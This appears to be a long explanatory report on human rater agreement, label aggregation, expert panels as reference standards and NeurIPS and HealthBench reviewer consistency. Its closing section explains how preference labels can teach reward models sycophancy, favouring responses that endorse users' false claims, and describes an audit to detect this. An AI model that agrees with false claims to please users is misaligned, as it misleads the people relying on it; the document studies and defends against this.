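Agreement usually drops further when raters have to choose the better of two responses. *PrivacyAlign*'s annotators agreed on 78.1 percent of these choices, with a kappa of 0.606. In a small pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three raters agreed 57.6 percent of the time on average, and the kappas for the three pairs ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, had three annotators choose among four labels. All three chose the same label on 39.18 percent of the items, and the published figures work out to about 57 percent agreement between any two annotators. The paper calls the 39.18 percent a high level of consistency because random guessing would give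 6.25 percent, but random guessing is a weak standard of comparison.

Experts disagree on open-ended questions as well. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, professionals who compared a model's work with a human expert's agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23 percent of their ratings favored GPT-5's work. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. Most of those scores were close to the maximum, so the experts may have agreed that the outputs were good and differed only over small distinctions.

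An average agreement score can also combine items on which raters agreed to very different degrees. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how far the human raters agreed. Depending on the benchmark, 3 to 50 percent of items had low consensus and 29 to 60 percent had partial consensus. The reference label for items like these may depend on who happened to rate them.

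*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest published figures for agreement on preferences, a weighted kappa of 0.890 on an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators rated each pair of responses. Before calculating kappa, the team kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and removed the pairs on which even those three were far apart. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same procedure on an earlier dataset and reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences and 0.843 after the cleaning. Kappa reached 0.878 once the team also removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

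Keeping only the annotators who agree most can produce agreement even among random answers. If five people answer a yes/no question by flipping coins, at least three must give the same answer, so the three closest answers always agree. A scale with more options makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. In the original *HelpSteer2* (2024) data, the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept only the three annotators most in agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotations that the published version had left out, and calculated a kappa of 0.389 for the preferences those annotations implied. For MultiPref, another preference dataset, it was 0.268. Filtering may well make the data better for training, but only the figure from before filtering shows how much people agree.

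### Changing the format and the annotators

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (CoMeDi workshop, 2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the format of the task. They took 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, each with two possible responses, and had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label them in two formats. In one format, the annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and either picked one as a little or much better, or picked neither. The same two people labeled each item in both formats, at different times. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

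The study found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, although developers usually collect comparisons because they believe this. When the researchers derived preferences from the separate ratings, two annotators agreed on 54 percent of the items, with a kappa of 0.38. When annotators compared the responses directly, they agreed on 59 percent, with a kappa of 0.40.

Individual labels changed much more than these totals. The same annotator expressed the same preference in both formats on only 60 percent of the items, about as often as two different annotators agreed within one format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. That goes further than the evidence, because no annotator labeled the items twice in the same format to show how much labels change anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants failed to repeat their preference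 32 percent of the time even though the format stayed the same. Many of the changes between formats were also mild, such as from a preference to no preference. In 88 percent of cases, the two answers matched or included a "no preference".

Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked at the items on which two annotators differed by three points or more, which made up about 10 percent of the ratings and 13 percent of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25. It would have been close to 1 if the same items had caused large disagreements in both formats, and roughly 0.11 to 0.15 if the sets were unrelated. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. With only two annotators per item, though, a large gap is partly due to chance, so the overlap would be low even if some items were always harder. Pooling the labels from both formats did not settle the disputed items, and alpha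 for the whole set stayed at 0.40.

They then replaced the annotators with small language models of up to 8 billion parameters, counting whichever response was more predictable to a model as its preference. The models agreed strongly with one another, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 for every pair but one, which had 0.75. They agreed only moderately with people, and they disagreed with one another on almost entirely different items than people did. Several pairs were a model and a fine-tuned version of it, so their agreement is not surprising. Larger models agreed with people more, and today's models are far larger. But a developer who judged the labels by agreement alone would have chosen the models' labels over the people's, without any evidence that they were more accurate.

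### Why annotators disagree

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, trace it to the data, the task and the annotators, and separate random variation from systematic variation. Each cause can leave a recognizable pattern:

| Cause | Where disagreement concentrates | When the same rater answers again | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Particular raters, even on easy items | The answer often changes | Attention checks, shorter sessions |
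| Missing knowledge | Difficult items | Guesses change, misconceptions persist | Sources, training, experts |
| Ambiguous question | Particular items, among all kinds of raters | The answer may change if both readings seem reasonable | Rewording the question |
| Unclear instructions | Many items, often in the same direction | The answer usually stays the same | Definitions and shared examples |
| Different values | Items that involve those values, between groups of raters | The answer usually stays the same | Very little |

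The patterns overlap, and telling them apart often takes a second measurement. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, which may reflect carelessness or close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had already removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other problems. Returning participants were still less consistent about slight preferences than about strong ones, as one would expect of attentive people who found some responses almost equally good.

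Missing knowledge is easier to overlook because annotators who share a misconception agree with each other, although those who guess give scattered answers. Xu and Jurgens report a study in which untrained annotators did no better than chance at distinguishing human text from text by GPT-3, a model from 2020. A developer can check for missing knowledge by giving some annotators more information, or by giving the same items to both experts and crowd workers, as later studies of summaries did. *PrivacyAlign*'s annotators saw an agent's responses but not the memories and tool results behind them, which may be one reason they agreed so little on what a response had left out.

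In Zhang and colleagues' example of an ambiguous request, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so even attentive raters can keep disagreeing about which is better. If the user had asked only for what the server would print on the screen, the raters would have had much less to disagree about.

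Unclear instructions affect a whole project rather than a single item. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one contractor mostly called a response "better", while those from another more often called it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their staff differently, although one contractor's prompts may also have been easier. Agreement also depends on the question. For *Rating the Raters* (2026), people answered ten questions about the same comments, and alpha was 0.81 for how respectful a comment was but 0.54 for a question about status. More precise instructions can raise agreement, but they sometimes make the labels less valid, as with the stereotypes in trial transcripts.

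Differences in values can cause disagreement even when raters are careful and informed and the question is clear. They tend to affect a person's answers to many related items. According to Xu and Jurgens, members of a community read gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and people's political and racial attitudes correlate with how toxic they find text, including text in African American English. But group membership is a poor substitute for asking people about their values. In one study they cite, moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. For tasks such as judging the similarity of words, demographic differences often explain little. In the *AttuneBench* pilot, the two raters who agreed least were also the furthest apart demographically, but three raters are far too few to establish a link.

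To estimate how common these causes are, Zhang and colleagues read a sample of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, unclear requests in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the responses in 14 and 24 percent. A single disagreement could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The shares are approximate, since the researchers who classified the cases agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59). The shares may also understate factual errors, because an error that a reader misses looks like a difference in taste.

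### Ways of combining labels

Majority vote discards the correct answer when the raters who know it are outnumbered. Xu and Jurgens consider this a particular risk in complex tasks. If raters are asked who the president of South Africa is, two who last followed its politics in 2017 will outvote one who knows that Ramaphosa has since taken office.

Filtering out unusual ratings can hide the minority view entirely. Suppose four raters compare two responses on HelpSteer's scale, where negative numbers favor the first response, and give scores of −3, 1, 2 and 2. Keeping only the three closest ratings removes the −3 and leaves a clear preference for the second response. But the rater who gave the −3 may have been the only one to notice that the second response cited a nonexistent court case.

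In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for weighting raters by their estimated accuracy when nobody knows the true answers. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the method estimates each item's true label together with each rater's error rates. A typical version starts with the majority answers and compares each rater with them to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake, such as approving a bad output or rejecting a good one. It then uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

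On a yes/no question, a vote from a rater who is right 95 percent of the time multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is correct by 19, while matching votes from two raters who are each right 70 percent of the time multiply them by only about 5.4. The better rater's vote can therefore outweigh the opposing votes of two or three of the weaker raters, but not four.

This protects a correct minority only if the estimated accuracies are right, and the method estimates them from agreement. Suppose an expert is right about all 100 items, while three other raters share a misconception that makes them wrong about the same 30. The three always agree, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100 percent and the expert's at 70 percent, and repeating the steps doesn't change this. If two of them later disagree with two such experts because of the misconception, a majority vote would tie, but the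 weighted vote would favor the misconception. A shared misconception violates the method's assumption that raters err independently. The developer can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy on items with known answers. The method also assumes one true label per item, so when a question has two reasonable readings, it treats careful raters as inaccurate.

Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, argued in 2022 that researchers should keep the variation in human labels instead of treating it as noise. If 80 percent of raters call a comment harmless and 20 percent call it toxic, the dataset can record both shares. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that even these shares can mislead if raters had to choose one answer when they thought both were reasonable. They recommend asking raters to select every answer they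 consider reasonable, and they call the selected answers a response set.

Suppose 30 percent of raters choose "toxic" and 70 percent choose "not toxic". If half of the second group also find "toxic" reasonable, 65 percent of all raters find it reasonable. A company that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would keep this comment based on the forced choices, but remove it based on the response sets (all the labels each rater finds reasonable). Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from the forced choices alone, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options cover every combination, for example by including "both are reasonable".

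The difference affects which AI systems developers choose as automated judges. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, in which the usual forced-choice method sometimes selected judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. The number of raters also matters. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating per item differed from the whole population's decisions on 30 percent of the items.

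*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of written and spoken responses. It found that people agreed more on pairs of responses that AI ratings separated clearly. It proposes saving raters for the difficult cases, since a developer could send the clear pairs to fewer people. But if people and models share an error, they will also agree clearly, and the items they get wrong would then get the least checking.

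Keeping every label preserves a correct minority in the data but gives it no more influence. If one rater in five notices a false claim, the record shows that 20 percent of raters objected, but a majority vote still accepts the claim. To find such cases, a developer has to read the minority's reasons or check the claim. Training can also lose the record of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models strongly favored one response where annotators had split, even when trained on every individual label. Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each response and was better at identifying responses that would divide people.

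### Moral and political questions

Some questions that sound political have factual answers. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook et al., 2026) collects 500 contested events for which governments or political movements promote a version that conflicts with mainstream scholarship. In 1957, for example, a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and contaminated the surrounding villages. Officials said nothing or described a small industrial accident. Raters who had heard only the official version would agree with one another and be wrong. To settle the factual part of a question like this, a developer needs historical evidence rather than a larger or more representative sample of raters.

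MultiPref contains a harder case, in which a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed some methods. Researchers can study whether hitting a dog makes it more aggressive, but whether it is wrong to hit a dog that would come to no lasting harm is a moral question. If 70 percent of raters prefer the response that rejects physical discipline, the meaning of that figure depends on why the developer asked them.

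Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers may treat the 70 percent as evidence of what is right. Condorcet's jury theorem then supports the majority if its conditions hold. The evidence is strongest when people with different traditions and interests agree, because a shared bias is then less likely to explain their agreement. But whole societies have accepted slavery, and their agreement reflected shared customs and the interests of those whose opinions counted. People may also share biases because they are human, and adding raters would not remove those biases. If there are no moral truths, agreement cannot be evidence of them.

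A sample of annotators used to judge whether an AI is right should include people who know the relevant facts, have considered the arguments on both sides and come from different enough backgrounds that they're less likely to make the same errors. It should also include people who would be harmed by a mistake, or at least people who can speak for those who can't answer, such as a dog. It doesn't have to mirror the population. Discussion may improve the annotators' judgments but makes them less independent, so it helps to record each person's view beforehand.

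A company that wants to know whether the public will accept its chatbot's answer is asking a factual question about people's attitudes, and it can get a correct answer even if there are no moral truths. It needs a random sample of the relevant public, such as adults in the country where it offers the chatbot. With 1,000 people, a result of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points. A much larger group of volunteers or crowd workers may give a worse estimate, because people who choose to take part can differ from those who don't. The result applies only to that public at that time. If attitudes toward animals change, the public may stop accepting the same answer, even if the original survey was accurate.

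Agreement can also be part of a fair procedure for making a decision that affects people who disagree. On this view, people deserve a say because they have to live with the result, whether or not they are good judges of moral truth. The sample has to include every group with a claim to be heard, and a random sample may include too few members of a small group. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population will have about 50 members in a sample of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for that group's opinion. Recruiting 400 members reduces the margin to about 5 points. Researchers can then weight the answers so that the group counts for 5 percent of the total, or for more if the decision affects it more than other groups.

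Choosing those weights requires a view of what is fair. Xu and Jurgens found that researchers who study annotator disagreement mostly describe how results differ between groups and rarely say which result would be fair. For the question about pets, a company could give everyone the majority's answer, or it could explain the majority's objection and add that some owners disagree. A 70 percent majority is compatible with either response, and the choice depends on how much say the other 30 percent should have.

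## When to use an expert panel as the reference

An expert panel can serve as the reference when a question has a true answer that nobody can look up. For example, a child with a fever may have a bacterial infection, a viral infection or both, and a single test often can't settle which. To evaluate a new test for such a condition, medical researchers may ask a panel of specialists to review everything known about each patient and decide on a diagnosis. AI developers use panels in the same way when they treat the experts' answer as the reference label.

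An expert panel is a sensible reference when no better check is practical and the panel's members do well on similar cases with known answers. It is a poor substitute for a check that will settle the question. For example, if surgeons are going to remove and examine a lump next week, their finding is a better reference than the panel's prediction.

### Setting up the panel

A developer first has to decide who counts as an expert. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies and found that they often called panel members experts with little or no information to support it. The choice can greatly change the ratings. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had five crowdworkers and three experts rate each of 1,600 computer-written news summaries. The experts had all written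 papers or a thesis on summarization. The two groups' average scores had almost no correlation.

Narayanan (2026) reanalyzed the ratings in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* and found that the crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random. But their scores hardly depended on which of 16 systems had written a summary, while the experts' scores did. A developer who checked only whether raters were consistent would have accepted either group. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, but some cases are easy to judge. One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency and 5 for factual consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Its facts were correct, so the experts were right to mark down only its fluency.

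The next choice is how many experts to ask. Of the 63 studies in Bertens and colleagues' review that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. Two experts can't settle a disagreement by majority, and they disagree on 32 percent of cases if each is right 80 percent of the time on yes/no questions and they err independently. A third expert provides a majority, and a larger panel is right more often, especially if its members have different training and so are less likely to share mistakes.

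Some researchers save time by sending only the difficult cases to the whole panel, but then nobody checks for errors that the first readers share.

Each expert should record a judgment before hearing anyone else's. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians reviewed each patient's records without seeing one another's diagnoses or the result of the new test, and the majority decided. Hiding the test result prevents incorporation bias. A panel that sees the result may give it too much weight, and the test is then judged partly against its own result. However, Bertens and colleagues point out that a panel may make more mistakes without the result. Two of the studies they reviewed had the panel decide twice, before and after seeing the result.

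A test and a panel can also rely on the same ideas, even when neither has access to the other's answers. In *Reply to Schouten et al*, researchers who compared published criteria for a type of chronic pain with experts' classifications acknowledge that the two shared some concepts, which may have inflated the agreement between them. An AI's agreement with a panel could be inflated in the same way if the AI learned medicine from the panel's textbooks.

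Information gathered after the original decision can reduce this problem. *Symptom checkers*, on apps that suggest diagnoses and how urgently to seek care, recommends that clinicians judge each case after a follow-up period, when they can see how the illness developed. This requires contacting the patients again, including those the app told to stay at home.

The panel must also decide whether to discuss cases as a group. In the 2013 review, panels in 51 studies reached the diagnosis through group discussion, and 17 studies combined the panelists' individual judgments. Bertens and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend either method.

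Finally, the developer needs a rule for ties and unresolved disputes, and should choose it before seeing any labels. Researchers have called in another expert, looked for more information or taken a vote. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* describes a study that used the hospital's discharge diagnosis as the third vote when there were only two experts, and labeled cases without a majority "indeterminate". Leaving such cases out gives cleaner labels but tests the AI only on cases the experts found clear. One cardiovascular study in the 2013 review recorded the disease as absent whenever the panel disagreed, a rule that would mark an AI wrong for correctly detecting the disease in a disputed case.

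### What a second panel would have decided

A developer can have a second panel repeat the work to find out how much the labels depend on the particular experts. Researchers seldom report such a check. In 2013, only 17 of the 81 studies reported any figure for how reproducible the diagnoses were, and some of those figures compared individual members rather than panels. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) checked 30 papers from 2022 and 2023 and found that most did not report how well raters or panels agreed. They propose 20 items that researchers should report about expert assessments.

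Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three panels for each of two procedures, coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removing the uterus). Each panel had nine members, drawn at random from experts nominated by specialist societies. The panels for each procedure rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits of operating outweighed the risks.

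The heart panels agreed on whether an operation would be inappropriate in 94 to 96 percent of the scenarios, and the hysterectomy panels did in 70 to 88 percent. Kappa was only 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to patients who had had the operations, the share of operations classified as inappropriate varied by 100 percent depending on the panel.

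Two panels can agree on most cases and still differ this much if few cases fall into the category. Suppose one panel calls 5 of 100 operations inappropriate, and another calls those 5 and 5 others inappropriate. They agree on 95 percent of the operations, but the second panel finds twice as much overuse. A developer who uses a panel to estimate how often an AI gives dangerous advice faces the same risk. Shekelle and colleagues conclude that the criteria may help compare groups of patients but should not be the only basis for deciding an individual's care. By the same reasoning, a panel's labels may be good enough to compare two AI systems over hundreds of cases even if many individual labels are doubtful, as long as the panel's errors don't favor one system.

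The largest experiments of this kind come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014, its program chairs sent about 10 percent of the submissions to two separate committees, each of which decided which papers to accept. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

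Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of them. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.34. The 23.0 percent figure counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent. Again, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. A developer who had consulted only one committee would have thought those 24 cases were clear.

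Two committees can split without either being wrong. The organizers later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of responses, the leader called the paper a borderline case. In 45 percent, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. How important a paper is depends partly on taste. But some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Those disagreements were useful because they pointed to errors that a single committee would have let through.

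Even if the committees had agreed on everything, they could have been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct. Cortes and Lawrence tested the actual reviewers by comparing their scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

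Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But the 2021 results also suggest that panels have trouble ranking good work. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. As AI systems improve, more of the outputs that experts compare will be good, and differences between the outputs' scores may become less reproducible.

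### What conferring does to agreement

In the first round of SummEval, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. The experts then did a second round in which they could see one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71.

Fabbri and colleagues had experts recheck scores that were far apart. If one expert differed from another by more than 2 points while the other two were within 1 point of each other, only the outlier had to recheck. If the scores were far apart without this pattern, all three did. Suppose the experts give a summary 2, 5 and 5 for factual consistency because the first has noticed an invented quotation that the others missed. Only the expert who noticed it has to reconsider. Fabbri and colleagues recognized that the second round could pull scores toward the average, so they encouraged the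 experts to remain critical and discuss contested examples.

Agreement can rise without making the labels any better if outvoted experts switch to the majority answer. Suppose three independent experts are each right on 80 percent of yes/no questions. Any two of them agree on 68 percent of the questions. If whoever is outvoted switches sides, agreement rises to 100 percent, but the majority answers stay the same and are still right 89.6 percent of the time. The panel also loses its record of which questions the experts disagreed on.

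The case for conferring is that experts can correct each other's mistakes, such as misreading a scan, clicking the wrong score or overlooking a sentence in the article. Fabbri and colleagues held their second round partly to correct obvious mistakes. If only one member notices an invented quotation, discussion also lets that person show it to the others instead of being outvoted.

Agreement can also rise because the experts come to understand the question the same way. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha for summaries of product reviews rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds. The paper attributes the improvement on relevance to guidelines that standardized how raters judged importance. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) reports a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 on a similar task. Alpha for specificity rose the most, from 0.34 to 0.76. Raters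 had agreed fairly well from the start on whether a summary was faithful, which they could check against the reviews.

A developer can tell correction from conformity by including questions with known answers and comparing the accuracy of the majority answer before and after the discussion. The accuracy of individual experts is a misleading measure because it can rise when people merely give in to the majority, as it does in the example above, from 80 to 89.6 percent. If the discussion corrects mistakes, the majority answer should sometimes change, and more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

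For the other questions, the developer can record which experts changed their scores and why. An expert who persuades two colleagues by pointing to a sentence in the source has added evidence, while changing a score from 2 to 5 without giving a reason adds none. It also helps to have some experts recheck the same disputed items without seeing anyone's scores. They will catch many of their own mistakes, so if agreement rises more among the experts who do see the scores, the extra rise must come from what they learned from their colleagues or from pressure to conform.

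Another way to test whether discussion leads people toward the truth is to have two panels confer separately. If it does, the panels should move closer to each other, although they may still share errors. At NeurIPS in 2021, author replies and reviewer discussion hardly brought the two committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end.

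Studies of research grants have found something similar. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* reports that reviewers' scores generally move closer together after a discussion, although in some studies the discussion moved only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, earlier studies of larger panels found that discussion reduced raters' disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Agreement within a panel can therefore be a poor guide to what another panel would say. These results don't show whether discussion corrects factual mistakes, because neither grants nor conference papers have an answer key.

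A panel can get some of the benefits of discussion with less pressure to conform. In *OpinSummEval* (2023), annotators could discuss and refine the guidelines between rounds, but not which score to give, "to avoid false agreement". However, they repeated any batch with a kappa below 0.61. A rule like that can raise agreement by chance, because it repeats only the batches with low agreement.

### Physicians as the reference for AI

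HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, evaluates answers to health questions against written criteria. Physicians also judged whether a sample of answers met the criteria, which gave OpenAI a reference for checking its automated grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. They marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so the disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, close to that of the NeurIPS committees.

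About 94 percent of the cases had only two physicians, so most disagreements were ties. If every case had a true answer and the physicians erred independently and equally often, their rate of disagreement would mean that each was right about 87 percent of the time. Even a perfect grader would then match a single physician only that often. OpenAI's grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but this doesn't show how often the grader or the physicians were right.

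Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in the labels, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual graders changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty, but their test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded.

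Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded (28.0 percent of cases) than when there was no such uncertainty (13.2 percent). When only the medical knowledge was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4 percent. A developer may therefore gain more by adding a patient's age and medication to the question than by adding a third physician. The gain would probably be limited, since these types of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

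The low figure for uncertain medicine also shows why agreement doesn't mean a question is settled. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion. They could agree, for example, that it properly admitted uncertainty even if none of them knew which treatment would work.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time. HealthBench can't show how much, because no physician graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, abnormal cells that are hard to classify, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

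Experts may also be less accurate on a panel than at work. *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examines how managers at a major US hospital evaluated AI tools whose reference labels came from experts. It distinguishes experts' "know-what", the conclusions recorded in the labels, from their "know-how", the practices they use to deal with uncertainty. For instance, a radiologist who is unsure about a scan might compare it with an older one or call the patient's doctor. The tools did not incorporate this know-how, and the managers understood each tool's risks and benefits better once they discovered the gap. Experts on a panel should therefore have the records and methods they would normally use. If they have only the AI's inputs, the comparison may look fairer, but the labels are likely to contain more errors.

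### When the AI is right and the panel is wrong

A panel's mistakes limit how well an accurate AI can score. Suppose a panel is right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases. A perfect AI would score 90 percent. An AI that is right on 950 cases, with errors independent of the panel's, would match the panel on 860 and score 86 percent. Of its 140 answers marked wrong, 95 would actually be right.

An AI trained on the same panel's earlier labels could be less accurate but agree with the panel more often. Suppose it repeats 80 of the panel's 100 errors, because it has learned most of the panel's misconceptions, and makes 20 errors of its own. It is then right on 900 of the 1,000 cases but matches the panel on 960.

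| | AI with independent errors | AI trained on the panel's labels |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Score against the panel | 86% | 96% |
| Score after correcting only the disputed labels | 95.5% | 98% |

In the last row, the developer investigates every case on which the AI and the panel disagree, and corrects the label whenever the AI was right. The less accurate AI still comes out ahead, because the labels stay wrong in the cases where both the AI and the panel were wrong.

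The developer therefore also needs to check a random sample of the agreements against better evidence than the panel had, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis. In a sample of 100 agreements, the AI trained on the panel's labels would be wrong on about 8, and the other AI on fewer than 1. New experts who don't know which answer came from the AI can help with the disputed cases, but they may share the first panel's misconceptions.

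Reference answers written by people can be worse than an AI's. The articles in SummEval came with human-written summaries, which automatic metrics used as the standard. Experts gave these references an average of 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while BART, a model from 2019, got 4.18 and 4.25. Many references contained links or teasers for other articles, so a metric that rewards overlap with them penalizes a model for leaving these out. A single expert's verdict against an AI is also hard to rely on when professionals disagree as often as they did on GDPval.

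Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that comparisons between AI and people usually ignore this uncertainty, which can be large. Suppose two equally good panels agree on 70 percent of yes/no cases, and an AI also matches the first panel on 70 percent. The AI could match the second panel on anything from 40 percent of cases, if the two disagree with the first panel on entirely different cases, to 100 percent, if they disagree with it on the same ones. Before concluding that an AI is better or worse than experts, a developer should find out how much its score changes when different experts supply the labels.

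## How to check preference labels for a bias toward agreement

Preference labels record only which response people like better, while expert panels judge whether an answer is right. If raters tend to like responses that agree with the user, training on their labels can make the AI more likely to agree with users.

A developer can check existing labels for this bias if the dataset includes the user's messages and both responses. The procedure below follows *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta.

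### How the audit works

Suppose a user writes, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space. Can you write a caption for my photo of it?" One response gives a caption that calls the wall the only human structure visible from orbit. The other explains that this is a myth and offers a different caption. The dataset records which response a rater preferred.

The auditor first finds the claim in the user's message, here that the wall is visible from space. The auditor excludes the many messages that contain no claim, such as a request for a pancake recipe.

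The auditor then checks the claim against a reliable source, without knowing which response the labeler preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels for claims: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported by evidence, contested among experts, based on faith or values, and personal experience that an outsider can't check, such as "My boss yelled at me today." With the last label, the auditor doesn't have to call a response sycophantic just because it accepts a user's account of their day.

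Next, the auditor scores how far each response endorses the claim. The scale in the Meta study runs from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The caption that repeats the myth would score near the top, as implicit validation, because it treats the claim as true without telling the user "you're right".

Finally, the auditor compares the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and calculates a margin separately for valid and invalid claims. The margin is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response endorsed the claim more, minus the percentage in which it endorsed the claim less.

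### Why the split matters

Suppose 1,000 messages each contain one claim, and 900 of the claims are true. For each message, a rater compares a response that agrees with the claim to one that disputes it. The raters care only about accuracy and pick the accurate response 80 percent of the time, whether the user is right or wrong.

| Claims | Number | Agreeing response wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
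| Valid | 900 | 720 (80%) | +60 |
| Invalid | 100 | 20 (20%) | −60 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | +48 |

The raters have no bias toward agreement, but the agreeing response still wins 74 percent of all comparisons because the users are usually right.

A reward model would learn to reward accuracy if it could distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. If it can't, it can still predict most of the raters' choices by scoring the agreeing response higher. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a 74 percent win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.05. The reward model would apply the same gap to invalid claims, predicting that raters choose the false answer 74 percent of the time, when these raters actually chose it 20 percent of the time.

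A second group of raters might ignore accuracy and choose the agreeing response 74 percent of the time regardless of the claim, which would give the same total. The first group's labels are good, so that dataset just needs more invalid claims. Adding them would make the problem worse with the second group, whose labels are wrong for most invalid claims.

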